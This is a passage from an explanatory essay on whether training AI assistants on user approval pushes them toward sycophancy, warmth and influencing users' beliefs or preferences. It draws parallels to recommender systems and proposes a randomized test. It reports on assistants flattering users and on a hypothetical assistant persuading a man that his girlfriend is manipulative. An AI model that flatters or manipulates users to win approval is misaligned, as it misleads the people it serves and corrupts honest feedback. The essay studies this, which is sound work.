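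The researchers made the model warm directly rather than by training it on approval, so the trial doesn't show that approval training makes models more relationship-seeking. It may, since people liked the warm versions more at first. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. That fits the explanation, but companies changed many other things about their models over the same period.

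### How far the parallel with recommenders holds

The woman who came to love prank videos rated her feed higher because her preferences had changed. Few people in these studies clearly changed in that way. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wanted correct answers throughout, and GPT-4o's users probably liked agreement before the update. Some of Kirk and colleagues' participants may have come to want something new, but they enjoyed the warm versions less over time. If someone keeps returning to an assistant she likes less and less, her engagement will eventually be high while her reported satisfaction is low.

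Changed beliefs could still change preferences. If an assistant persuades a man that his girlfriend is manipulative, he may stop wanting to live with her. An influence incentive can involve a change in beliefs or in preferences, but the difference matters for the man because better information might correct a false belief and leave the new preference in place.

The incentive is weaker when training rewards more than approval. Developers also use tests of correctness, written principles and safety checks. The test of Anthropic's reward model suggests that these can offset some of the appeal of replies that users like too much. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations concerned software, where a user can often quickly check whether the answer works. Marriage advice gets no such test, so approval probably has more influence on what an assistant learns to say about it.

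A company could test directly for changed preferences by adapting the experiments suggested earlier for recommenders. It would randomly assign willing users to one of two assistants for several months, only one of them trained partly on user ratings. Both groups would then rate the same replies from both assistants. The group that hadn't used the approval-trained assistant should have some time to get used to it before rating, so that the company doesn't mistake discovery for a change in preferences.
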